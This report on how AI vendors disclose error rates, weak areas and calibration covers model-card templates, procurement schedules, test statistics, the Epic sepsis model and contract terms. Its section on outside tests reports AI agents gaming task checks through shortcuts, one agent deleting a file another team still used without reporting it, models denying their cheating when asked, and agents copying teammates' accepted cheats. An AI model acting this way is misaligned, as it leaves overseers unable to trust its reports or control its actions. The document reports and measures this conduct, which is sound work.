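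American rules for health software are more detailed than Article 13. The health department's technology office certifies electronic health record systems, which hospitals use to store and view patients' files. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool the system's vendor supplies, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of infection. The requirement took effect at the start of 2025.

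Several of the attributes belong in an error profile, including the situations and patients for which users should be cautious, the tool's known limitations, and how well its training data matches the setting where hospitals will use it. The vendor must also report measures of the tool's validity separately for data from the same source as its training data and for data from elsewhere. A tool might be right 90% of the time at the hospitals that supplied its training data but 75% at others, and a new customer needs the second figure.

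The rule has gaps, too. A vendor may state that results on outside data aren't available. It can also choose its own measure of validity, and some popular measures don't assess calibration. Suppose a tool gives a risk of 40% to patients whose true risk is 20%, and 20% to those whose true risk is 10%. It would score exactly as well on a test of ranking as a tool that gave the true figures, because both put the patients in the same order. If a hospital buys a tool from another company and connects it to its record system, the record vendor doesn't have to find the missing attributes.

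A different regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversees medical devices. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended that manufacturers use the labelling to explain what the model does, how well it performs, including for different groups of patients, and its known limitations. The guidance also included a sample model card. FDA guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover software that isn't a medical device, such as most tools for billing or insurance claims. But the FDA reviews many devices before they are sold and can question manufacturers about their evidence. Buyers of ordinary business software can't rely on a regulator to do this.

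In December 2025, the technology office proposed removing the source attributes from certification. The proposal, HTI-5, was part of a wider cut in the requirements for record systems. A hospital that wants to cite the attributes in a tender should check whether the certification criteria still include them, but it can put the same list in its contract either way.

The office's case for removal was mainly about cost, since vendors must collect, display and update the information for every tool. Developers had raised similar objections while the office was preparing HTI-1, and some feared that the disclosures would expose trade secrets. Removal could both help and hurt hospitals. They probably pay for some of this work through higher prices, and a doctor in the middle of a shift is unlikely to read 31 items about a risk score. But a small hospital without data scientists can't easily test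 a tool itself, and if the requirement goes, it would have to rely on whatever the vendor chose to disclose.

The cost argument is stronger against some attributes than others. To judge a tool, a hospital needs to know its known limitations and its results at other hospitals, but not who funded its development. If doctors don't read the list, the office could cut it to the limitations and results and have vendors give these to the hospital's purchasing team. The team needs them only before it signs and when the tool changes.

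## Proposals for standard disclosure of errors, weak areas and calibration

American and European rules leave vendors to decide most of what they publish about errors. Since 2018, researchers, companies and hospital groups have proposed templates that would make some of those decisions for them. Specific fields leave vendors less discretion. A vendor can fill a field marked "limitations" with a general warning, but a field for the error rate on handwritten records requires a number or an admission that nobody measured it.

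### Templates for test results

IBM researchers made one of the earliest proposals, shortly before Mitchell and colleagues published the model card. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity from telecommunications and transport. In this declaration, a supplier gives written assurance that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet would cover the finished service rather than each model inside it, because a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe.

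Vendors would fill in the sheet voluntarily and run the tests themselves. Arnold and colleagues argued that the industry should standardise the metrics and test conditions, because vendors may pick ones that flatter their products. With a precise enough specification, customers could repeat a test themselves, and vendors could avoid the expense of an outside laboratory. Vendors would also break down each result by categories that matter to their customers, such as region or age group. The sheet would list the scenarios the vendor had tested and describe how the service might respond to untested ones.

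If vendors of claims tools had adopted the proposal by Arnold and colleagues, an insurer could directly compare the tools' error rates on handwritten records. But Arnold and colleagues left the choice of metrics to a later agreement among suppliers, customers and standards bodies, and vendors still mostly choose their own tests.

In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (August 2026) propose "Fairness Cards" for reporting whether a model treats groups of people differently. Their proposal, which focuses on stereotypes, shows how much the choice of test can matter. The same problem affects tests of factual errors.

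They tested one small, freely downloadable model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four kinds of prompt about men and women described as Christian or Muslim. A program counted the replies that contained any of 12 stereotype words, such as "submissive" or "fanatical". The table gives the rate for whichever group fared worst.

| Request | Replies with a stereotype word, worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
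| Continue a story | 23% |
| Explain an incident at work | 13% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would pass this model after testing only memos, but fail it after testing any of the others. The rates also vary by chance. When the researchers changed only the random seed, which sets the model's random choices, the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

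A claims tool might similarly make few errors when an adjuster asks for a list of diagnoses and many more when she asks for a letter explaining a decision. A vendor that tested only lists could publish an accurate error rate that would be of little use for judging the letters.

A Fairness Card has eight mandatory fields. One describes the vendor's test methods: the types of request, the rewordings tried, the number of runs, the model's settings and the treatment of refusals. Other fields cover the scoring method and the plan for monitoring the product after release. Vladimirova and colleagues also recommend publishing the worst group's result and a margin of uncertainty next to any headline figure. For a commercial product, the card has to cover the standing instructions and filters as well as the model, so the test would include the integrator's additions.

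### Templates for limits on use

Hospitals have a disclosure template designed for purchasing. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, released a draft model card in October 2024. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, compared the card to a nutrition label in Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare*. Aidoc, which makes medical imaging software, completed the first one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. In June 2025, CHAI previewed a public registry of completed cards, backed by 36 health systems and AI partners.

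CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024) covers performance and has fields for "Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases" and for known risks and limitations. Another field lists any foundation model inside the product, so a hospital can look up that model's own card. The vendor of the claims tool might enter "handwritten medical records" as a cautioned setting, which would be a level 2 disclosure. But it could instead write "output may be inaccurate" under known limitations, which would be only level 1.

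DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), a template from Duke University's health innovation institute, has a more unusual field, "Discontinue use if:". To fill it in properly, a vendor has to name an observable sign that the tool no longer works well enough. An entry might read "more than 5% of summaries in a monthly sample alter a diagnosis". The hospital would then know what to count once the tool is in use. The template also has a separate section for monitoring.

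### A running record of faults

Most cards describe a product on the day of its release. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala and colleagues, all at the software company Red Hat, propose a "hazard-aware system card" that would also record what went wrong later. Its essential parts include a log of known hazards, the safeguards against each one, and a list of the faults the current version fixes.

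The field closest to an error profile is the "hazard probability score", the probability that a hazard will occur given a particular input. For the claims tool, an entry could list the chance of an altered dose as 9% for a handwritten note and 1% for a typed one. That would be a level 3 disclosure if the vendor also described its test.

Each hazard would also get an identifier, modelled on the public numbering system for software security flaws. In the paper's invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice when they ask about celebrity wellness trends. The vendor assigns the fault the number ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, changes the standing instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card. The sample entry lists the hazard and the changes but omits how often the bad advice appeared before or after the fix. Its link to the incident report is internal, so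 customers couldn't look up the figure there.

The numbering may also suit security flaws better than confident errors. Two companies can usually agree that they have the same flaw in the same code, and a patch can remove it. A tendency to misread handwriting has no single location, and one vendor might log it as a scanning fault while another logs it as a hallucination. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would like a central body to manage the numbers, and accept that without one, companies will produce overlapping identifiers.

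| Template | Conditions | Error rates | Confidence data | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSheets | Results by category, tested scenarios | Yes, with standard metrics | No separate section | No separate section |
| Hazard-aware system card | Intended use, limitations, hazard log | Probability of each hazard | Not an essential part | Version history and fixes |
| Fairness Card | Types of request, groups of people | Yes, with margins of uncertainty | Uncertainty of the test result, not of each answer | Version numbers and repeat tests |
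| CHAI card | Settings to avoid, known limitations | Performance metrics | Only if the vendor chooses it as a metric | Version number and release date |

A vendor could complete any of these without publishing calibration data.

### Data sheets and driving domains

Engineers have long bought electronic components on the basis of the maker's data sheet, which lists the voltages and temperatures the part can survive, the narrower range in which it should operate, and its performance under stated test conditions. Curves show how performance changes between those conditions. A temperature sensor might be accurate to within half a degree at 25°C and two degrees at −40°C, and an engineer can read the likely error at −10°C from the curve.

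A vendor could draw similar curves for a claims tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool misstates a fact in 2% of summaries of 50-page files, 4% at 150 pages and 11% at 300. An insurer could use this curve to decide to split long files. A risk-coverage curve can similarly help an insurer decide how to use the tool's confidence figures.

The comparison with engineering components fails when the relevant conditions have no natural scale. Temperature runs from cold to hot, so a sensor that works at 20°C and at 30°C will almost certainly work at 25°C. Language models don't allow this kind of inference, because they may fail on only one of four near-identical questions, as Kelly and colleagues found. There are also many combinations of conditions to consider. Just ten factors, such as language and subject, with five values each, produce 9,765,625 combinations. A cloud model may also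 change after the buyer chooses it, unlike a component.

Automated driving offers a precedent for disclosing weak areas. SAE International, an engineering body, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as road type, weather and time of day. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, drivers could use it only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h.

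An integrator could define such a domain for the claims tool as printed records in English or Polish, up to 200 pages long. It could also enforce these limits, because software can detect page count, language and, with some errors, handwriting. When the tool detected a handwritten note, it would abstain and send the note to an adjuster rather than risk a confident error.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this as easily, because it sells the model for almost any use. Some failure conditions are also hard for software to detect, such as the stated purpose of a task, which affected GPT-6 Astra's work. So the precedent suits an integrator whose product has one job much better than it suits the developer. Even then, a domain only describes where a tool should work, so the buyer still needs an error rate for the files inside it.

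### Tests published by outsiders

An outside tester can measure vendors' models and publish the results instead of waiting for the vendors to complete a template. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched such a service, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat by taking a shortcut that satisfies the check on a task without doing the job properly.

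The results for 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

These figures let a buyer compare competing models on the same test, run by somebody who didn't build them, which developers' cards rarely do. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Google makes both. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% and the older Opus 5 in 14.1%. An insurer whose vendor offers a choice of models could use these differences to decide which to try first.

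Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports the figures as shares of scenarios, which can't be right, since those would all be multiples of 4%. The average can hide a failure condition. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1%. If that one scenario resembled claims work, the insurer would have chosen badly. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so a buyer can check for such a pattern.

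Small differences between published rates may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the true rate could be well below the published rate or nearly twice as high.

Cheating overlaps only partly with confident error, since an agent can misread a medical record without cheating, or take a forbidden shortcut and admit it. Whether agents admit to cheating matters a great deal to buyers. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most wouldn't admit to it when asked. The cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026). Because the test used different tasks and mostly older models, buyers can't combine its rates with Gray Swan's.

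Testers can also miss cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, used software to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. It warns that the software may have missed other cases, so its figures may understate how often the models cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method can't measure how often an agent finds other shortcuts.

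An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents that rarely cheated on their own saw a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A vendor that splits claims work among several agents could therefore get much worse results than a single-agent test suggests.

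Users' reports come from real settings but have other weaknesses. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking, a form of cheating, and 17% as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. They can still suggest conditions that a formal test should include.

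Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to the developers it ranks, so buyers have good reason to value the detailed data it publishes with the scores. The greater limitation is that Gray Swan tests models, while the insurer buys a product with its own scanner, instructions and filters.

### Objections and replies

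AWS withholds accuracy figures, saying that errors depend on each customer's content, and Arnold and colleagues also doubted that one list of items could suit every industry. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that if results change with the setting, customers have more reason to see by how much. This variation is a strong objection to a single accuracy figure for a general-purpose model. It is a much weaker objection to a template for one task, such as summarising medical records, because vendors could all test the same kinds of document. CHAI has moved partway towards such a template by limiting its card to health.

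Any published figure also goes out of date. Gray Swan's tracker lists five OpenAI and Google models dated between 10 and 18 November alone. Sidhpurwala and colleagues answer that software can generate the card each time a company builds a new version, and can block a release if required entries are missing. This would keep version numbers, settings and automatically marked test results current. People would still have to check a sample of summaries against the original files, which is the expensive part. A figure for an old version is still useful if the vendor reruns the same test on the new one, because the buyer can then see what changed.

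If a test is published, its questions may also end up in a model's training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, but customers then can't repeat the test, which Arnold and colleagues wanted them to be able to do. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying the kinds of files to test and what to measure, without prescribing the files themselves. It might require 500 scanned medical records, a fifth of them handwritten, and a count of altered dates, doses and amounts. The vendor, a laboratory and the insurer could each assemble their own files and compare results.

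The test recipe should also specify the share of difficult files, because a vendor could otherwise improve its score by leaving out the hardest scans. In a similar case, the economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that providers had shifted towards healthier patients after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, and that sicker patients did worse.

Lawyers may worry that a published weakness will become evidence against the company. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that customers could treat a documented risk as a sign of negligence, but they respond only to the concern about attackers. Some evidence comes from medicine, where the University of Michigan's health system began in 2001 to tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell afterwards,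 though claims may also have been falling elsewhere in the state. Michigan also paid people promptly, whereas publishing a model card involves no compensation, so the study only weakens the assumption that candour must increase claims.

Better evidence supports the worry about silent competitors. In theory, buyers should assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing, so every company except the worst should disclose. The economist Alan Mathios tested this in a 2000 study of salad dressings sold before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the change, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't. After it, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about dressings without labels.

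Voluntary error profiles would probably work the same way, with companies publishing good results and leaving out bad ones. Sidhpurwala and colleagues hope that companies will disclose more in stages because customers reward openness. The salad dressing example suggests that this won't be enough unless the law requires disclosure or large buyers agree to treat a blank field as a bad result.

Disclosure could also help criminals. A fraudster who reads that the claims tool misreads handwriting might start submitting handwritten receipts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the hazard but keep the details of how to exploit it private, and they point out that openness has helped programmers find and fix security flaws faster. The comparison is imperfect because a vendor can often patch a security flaw within days, while poor reading of handwriting may last through several releases. But an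 adjuster who knows about the weakness can read every handwritten receipt herself, and a fraudster could discover the weakness anyway by submitting a few. The case for secrecy is stronger for details such as the score below which the tool sends a claim to a person. A vendor can give buyers those details in confidence.

Finally, buyers may not read what vendors publish. Yannis Bakos and colleagues found in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. A purchasing team has more money at stake and more time, and software could compare a machine-readable card with the team's requirements. Disclosure may also change how sellers behave. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Daniel Ho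 and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the fall in illness to an unrelated salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier numbers. The grades may therefore have raised scores without reducing illness, and vendors could similarly learn to improve a published figure without improving the performance it is meant to measure.

### What is ready for a standard

Lists of weak areas are the closest to ready. They need no new measurement, and CHAI's card already has a field for them. What they lack is a common set of conditions, so that a buyer can tell a condition that causes no trouble from one that nobody tested. A standard for document tools could list perhaps 20 conditions and require one of three answers for each:

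| Condition | Vendor's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Handwriting | Tested, more errors |
| Files over 200 pages | Tested, no clear difference |
| Records in Polish | Not tested |

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may favour a provider that hasn't looked for problems. Requiring vendors to write "not tested" where they haven't run a test would close this gap by making the omission visible. A vendor could still run a weak test and report no difference, so it should also state how many files it tested.

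Standard error profiles are feasible now for only some tasks. For tasks with one right answer per question, such as recalling a fact or copying a date from a form, a standard could already require vendors to report the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each condition. Buyers could then calculate whichever error rate they prefer. Summaries are harder because reviewers may disagree about whether an omitted detail matters, and the industry has no shared set of test files. A standard for summaries could start with altered dates, doses and amounts, which reviewers can check against the record, and add omissions once testers can show that they agree on which ones matter.

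Calibration is the least ready of the three for standard disclosure, although the mathematics is well established. Many products show no confidence figure, and vendors have no agreed way to attach one to a whole page of text. Requiring every vendor to provide one now could fill products with percentages that mean very little. But a vendor that already shows adjusters "90% sure" could fairly be required to report, for each type of document, how many answers received that label and how many of those were right. Those counts would have exposed the problem with handwritten notes in the earlier example of a tool that labelled everything "90% sure".

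## What a buyer should ask for, and how to check the answers

Until a standard exists, buyers can put these questions in their own tenders, the documents that invite vendors to bid. The schedule below assumes the insurer wants a claims tool that answers set questions about each file, such as the date of an operation or the total of an invoice, and gives a confidence figure with each answer. The vendor's answers are all invented, and the adequate ones mostly describe a single test of 2,000 questions.

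### A disclosure schedule

| Item | Question | Adequate answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Which model, settings, scanner and instructions produce the answers, and when does another model step in? | Model X, version 4.2, medium reasoning; scanner Y; instructions attached. About 2% of requests go to model Z, and the log shows which. | We use the best models from leading providers. |
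| Error rates | On files like ours, how many answers were right, wrong and withheld? | Of 2,000 questions: 1,780 right, 60 wrong, 160 withheld. | The tool is 97% accurate. |
| Results by condition | What are those numbers for each type of document? | Typed pages: 30 wrong of 1,600. Handwritten pages: 30 wrong of 400. | The tool handles all common formats. |
| Weak areas | Where is the tool less reliable, and what haven't you tested? | Handwriting, and tables that run over two pages. We haven't tested Polish. | As with any AI, results may vary. |
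| Abstention | What happens when the file doesn't contain the answer? | In a separate test of 200 such files, it said so in 188 and invented an answer in 12. | The tool knows when it is unsure. |
| Calibration | How many answers got each confidence label, and how many of those were right? | 99.5%: 994 of 1,000. 98%: 489 of 500. 90%: 297 of 340. | Our scores use a proprietary method. |
| Human review | Which answers should a person check, and how many errors does that leave? | Everything labelled 98% or lower. That left 6 errors in 1,000 unchecked answers. | Customers should keep a human in the loop. |
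| Date and method | When did you test, on which version and whose files, and who marked the answers? | October 2026, version 4.2, random files from three insurers; two adjusters marked each answer. | We test continuously against industry benchmarks. |

A vendor could draw the evasive answer about error rates from the same test as the adequate one. The tool gave 1,840 answers, of which 1,780 (97%) were right. But that figure leaves out the 160 questions that staff would have to answer themselves, and it doesn't show that the error rate was 1.9% on typed pages and 7.5% on handwritten ones.

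For a tool that writes summaries, the counts should cover altered and omitted details, and for an agent, false reports of finished work.

"We haven't tested that" is an acceptable answer to any of these questions, because the insurer then knows what to test itself. The insurer should state in the tender that an admitted gap will score better than a vague assurance. Buyers can act on a weakness that a vendor admits. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. In one city, a drone vendor explained where its system was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places.

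Even when vendors supplied figures, many of the employees didn't know how to interpret them. A privacy specialist said her department asked for performance measures but couldn't tell whether the reported values were good enough.

### When an answer can go unchecked

A buyer can work out what is good enough from two of its own costs. Suppose an adjuster takes about five minutes to check one answer against the file, which costs the insurer $4, and an error that nobody catches costs $200 on average. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, leaving it unchecked costs (1 − *p*) × $200 on average. This is less than the $4 for checking only when *p* is greater than:

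1 − 4/200 = 98%

If an error would cost $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold rises to 99.8%. These thresholds are right only if the adjuster catches every error. If she catches 80% of them, checking a wrong answer that would cost $200 saves $160 on average, so the threshold for that case falls to 1 − 4/160, or 97.5%.

The threshold helps only if the tool's confidence labels are accurate. Suppose the tool gives 10,000 answers a year, and the insurer uses its own files to test a sample of answers with each label.

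| Confidence label | Answers a year | Cost of checking them all | Expected loss if unchecked and the label is accurate | Right in the insurer's test | Expected loss if unchecked, at the tested rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 6,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | 99% | $12,000 |
| 98% | 2,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 90% | $40,000 |
| 90% | 2,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | 85% | $60,000 |

Checking every answer would cost $40,000. If the labels were accurate, the insurer could check only the answers labelled 90% and expect a total cost of $22,000, including missed errors. (Checking the 98% group would cost exactly as much as leaving it alone, so the insurer might as well save its staff the work.)

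At the rates in the insurer's own test, the same policy would cost $60,000 a year. Answers labelled 98% are right only 90% of the time, so each unchecked answer in that group loses $20 on average, five times the cost of checking it. Ignoring the labels and checking every answer would cost less. If the insurer keeps using the labels but also checks the 98% group, the total drops to $28,000. That is $12,000 a year less than checking everything, so the labels save money even though none of them is accurate.

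Separate results for each condition, such as typed or handwritten pages, can save the insurer more. Suppose 1,500 of the answers labelled 98% come from typed pages and are right 99% of the time, while 500 come from handwriting and are right 63% of the time. Overall, these answers are right 90% of the time. The insurer can check only the handwritten ones for $2,000 and accept an expected loss of $3,000 on the typed ones, instead of spending $8,000 to check them all.

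### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a prediction tool that did much worse in use than its vendor's figures suggested. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a statistical formula, but hospitals needed to know when it failed, just as buyers of language models do.

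Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model scored 76% to 83%, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found a score of 63%.

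The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to examine eight patients to find one case. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the study, but the results differed largely because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by identifying patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't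 the one that matters to hospitals.

Buyers of other tools should therefore ask what a vendor counted as a correct answer. For instance, a claims vendor might count a date as correct if it matches the claim form, while the insurer needs it to match the medical record.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 47% to 83% in other hospitals' tests of the original model. Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a published clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

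*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version beat the original at every site and scored 82% to 92%, in line with the 83% to 86% Epic had reported. But its performance varied a great deal between sites. Michigan had to set the alert at a risk score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

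The workload also depends on what counts as a correct alert. At Michigan, staff would have to look into eight alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at any point during the stay, but 69 to find one who developed it within four hours.

Epic disclosed a specific failure condition for the new version. It advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. This warning matters more at some hospitals than at others. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory for this reason and 30% at Michigan. Each hospital had to find out for itself how often the condition occurred, and the researchers advise every hospital to test the model locally.

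Published evidence doesn't necessarily change what buyers use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### Testing the tool on the buyer's own files

An insurer can run a similar test with a few hundred files. Two adjusters should each work out the right answers from a file before they see the tool's answers, because a fluent wrong answer might sway them. A third can settle disagreements. At $4 per adjuster for each answer, most answers cost $8 to check.

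A test with no errors doesn't prove that a tool makes none, as the statistician Martin Bland explains in *Detecting a single event*. The "rule of three" gives a quick upper limit. If a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. In an example from *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010), a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages can be 95% confident only that fewer than 15% of pages have one.

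No errors in 300 cases suggests an error rate below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be about 5% (0.99^300).

Measuring a rate takes more cases than setting an upper limit. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the insurer needs about this many:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a rate of about 2% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 753 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

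| What the insurer wants to know | Test | Cost at $8 an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the error rate below 2%? | 150 answers, no errors | $1,200 |
| Is it below 2%, allowing for some bad luck? | 315 answers, at most two errors | $2,520 |
| Is it below 1%? | 300 answers, no errors | $2,400 |
| Is it 2%, give or take one point? | 750 answers | $6,000 |
| Is it 2%, give or take half a point? | 3,000 answers | $24,000 |
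| Are answers labelled 98% much worse than that? | 100 answers; six or more errors mean yes | $800 |

The last test would very probably have uncovered the problem in the worked purchase. If the label is accurate, a sample of 100 answers will contain six or more errors less than 2% of the time. If only 90% of the answers are right, the sample will contain that many errors about 94% of the time. So for $800, the insurer would very probably have avoided the $32,000 a year it stood to lose by trusting the labels.

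A small test that allows no errors is cheap, but a good tool can fail it. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 47% chance of giving 150 answers without a mistake, but a 79% chance of passing the 315-answer test, which allows two errors. Vendors have good reason to ask for the larger test and could offer to pay for it.

#### Sampling by condition

The insurer should choose files at random within each important condition, taking more from rare conditions than a simple random sample would include, and then weight the results by how common each condition is in normal use. Suppose it tests 300 typed files and finds three errors, and tests 300 handwritten files and finds 27. The combined error rate is 5%, but if only a tenth of the insurer's files are handwritten, it should expect a rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.8%, in normal use.

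The sample-size formulas also assume the cases are independent. Ten answers from one badly scanned file may all be wrong for the same reason, so 750 answers from 75 files provide much less evidence than 750 answers from 750 files. The simplest solution is to test one answer per file.

Some of the files should lack the answer to the question, and some questions should contain a mistake, such as naming the wrong knee. The insurer can then see whether the tool declines to answer or corrects the mistake.

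#### Keeping the test hidden

The insurer can give each vendor about 50 practice files and a description of the test, and keep the remaining files private to stop vendors from tuning their tools to the test. Running the test still sends those files to the vendor's computers, so the contract should forbid the vendor from inspecting or training on them.

If a vendor's tool fails the test and the vendor fixes it, the buyer should retest it on new files and limit the number of retests. A tool with a true error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of getting 150 answers in a row right. With ten attempts, its chance of doing so at least once is 39%.

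Buyers should also run the test on the product their staff will use. Zava advises doing this during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model doesn't show how the final service behaves.

#### Testing again after changes

When the model changes, the insurer should run the old and new versions on the same files and examine the answers that differ. Suppose the old version makes 15 errors in 750 answers. The new version corrects five of them but makes 20 errors on answers the old version got right, for a total of 30. If the two versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 20 to five would occur only about once in 250 comparisons, so the insurer has strong evidence that the new version is worse.

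The insurer needs software to run these comparisons, and a vendor can withdraw that too. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company using OpenAI's tools to test a replacement for that model would have had to rebuild its tests just when it needed them.

A tool can also get worse when the model stays the same but the buyer's cases change. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported being alerted too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients may have caused the excess alerts. An insurer that starts to cover a new region or accept photographs should retest its tool even if the vendor has changed nothing.

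### Contract terms

The completed schedule should become part of the contract. Vendors' standard terms usually disclaim accuracy, so the contract should also state that the schedule takes precedence over them. The vendor would then warrant that it ran the tests it described, that the numbers are correct, and that it knows of no other significant weak area. If any of this is untrue, the warranty gives the buyer a legal remedy for misrepresentation (Business Law Today, 2024).

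A buyer can also ask for a promise about future performance, which is harder to get. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) offers AI buyers model contract terms in which the vendor warrants that outputs will be "materially accurate" and accepts maximum rates for hallucinations and refusals. The drafters, most of them lawyers at companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One, expect vendors to object that accuracy is probabilistic, that the two sides may disagree about how to measure it, and that results depend on the customer's files.

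They suggest that buyers accept statistical targets, spell out the measurement method, and limit the targets to tasks that both sides can measure. These are reasonable answers, but the vendor's objections are much weaker against a warranty that covers only the schedule. The vendor knows what it found in its own tests, even though it can't predict every result on the insurer's files. The insurer should therefore ask for the warranty on disclosures first.

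An insurer that borrows the performance terms should change three of them.

- Bridge and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of outputs with inaccurate, invented or unsupported claims. A summary that leaves out an allergy wouldn't count, so the insurer should add a separate limit for omissions.
- The limit on refusals could encourage guessing. Suppose the tool withholds 80 answers in every 1,000 and the contract allows 50. The vendor could comply by making the tool guess in 30 cases. If half of those guesses are wrong and nobody checks them, the insurer loses $3,000 to avoid 30 checks that would have cost $120. The limit should exclude files that don't contain the answer, and should never apply without a limit on wrong answers.
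- The vendor's own data settles any dispute about performance. The buyer's hidden test would be a fairer basis, with an outside expert to settle disagreements about individual answers.

Bridge and colleagues left blank the part of their template that would define the tasks, test files and measurement methods, and they put the whole subject under "Possible Future Issues". But *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that the law firm Morgan Lewis is seeing more contracts with accuracy thresholds and duties to fix shortfalls, though it adds that the thresholds take a lot of time to write.

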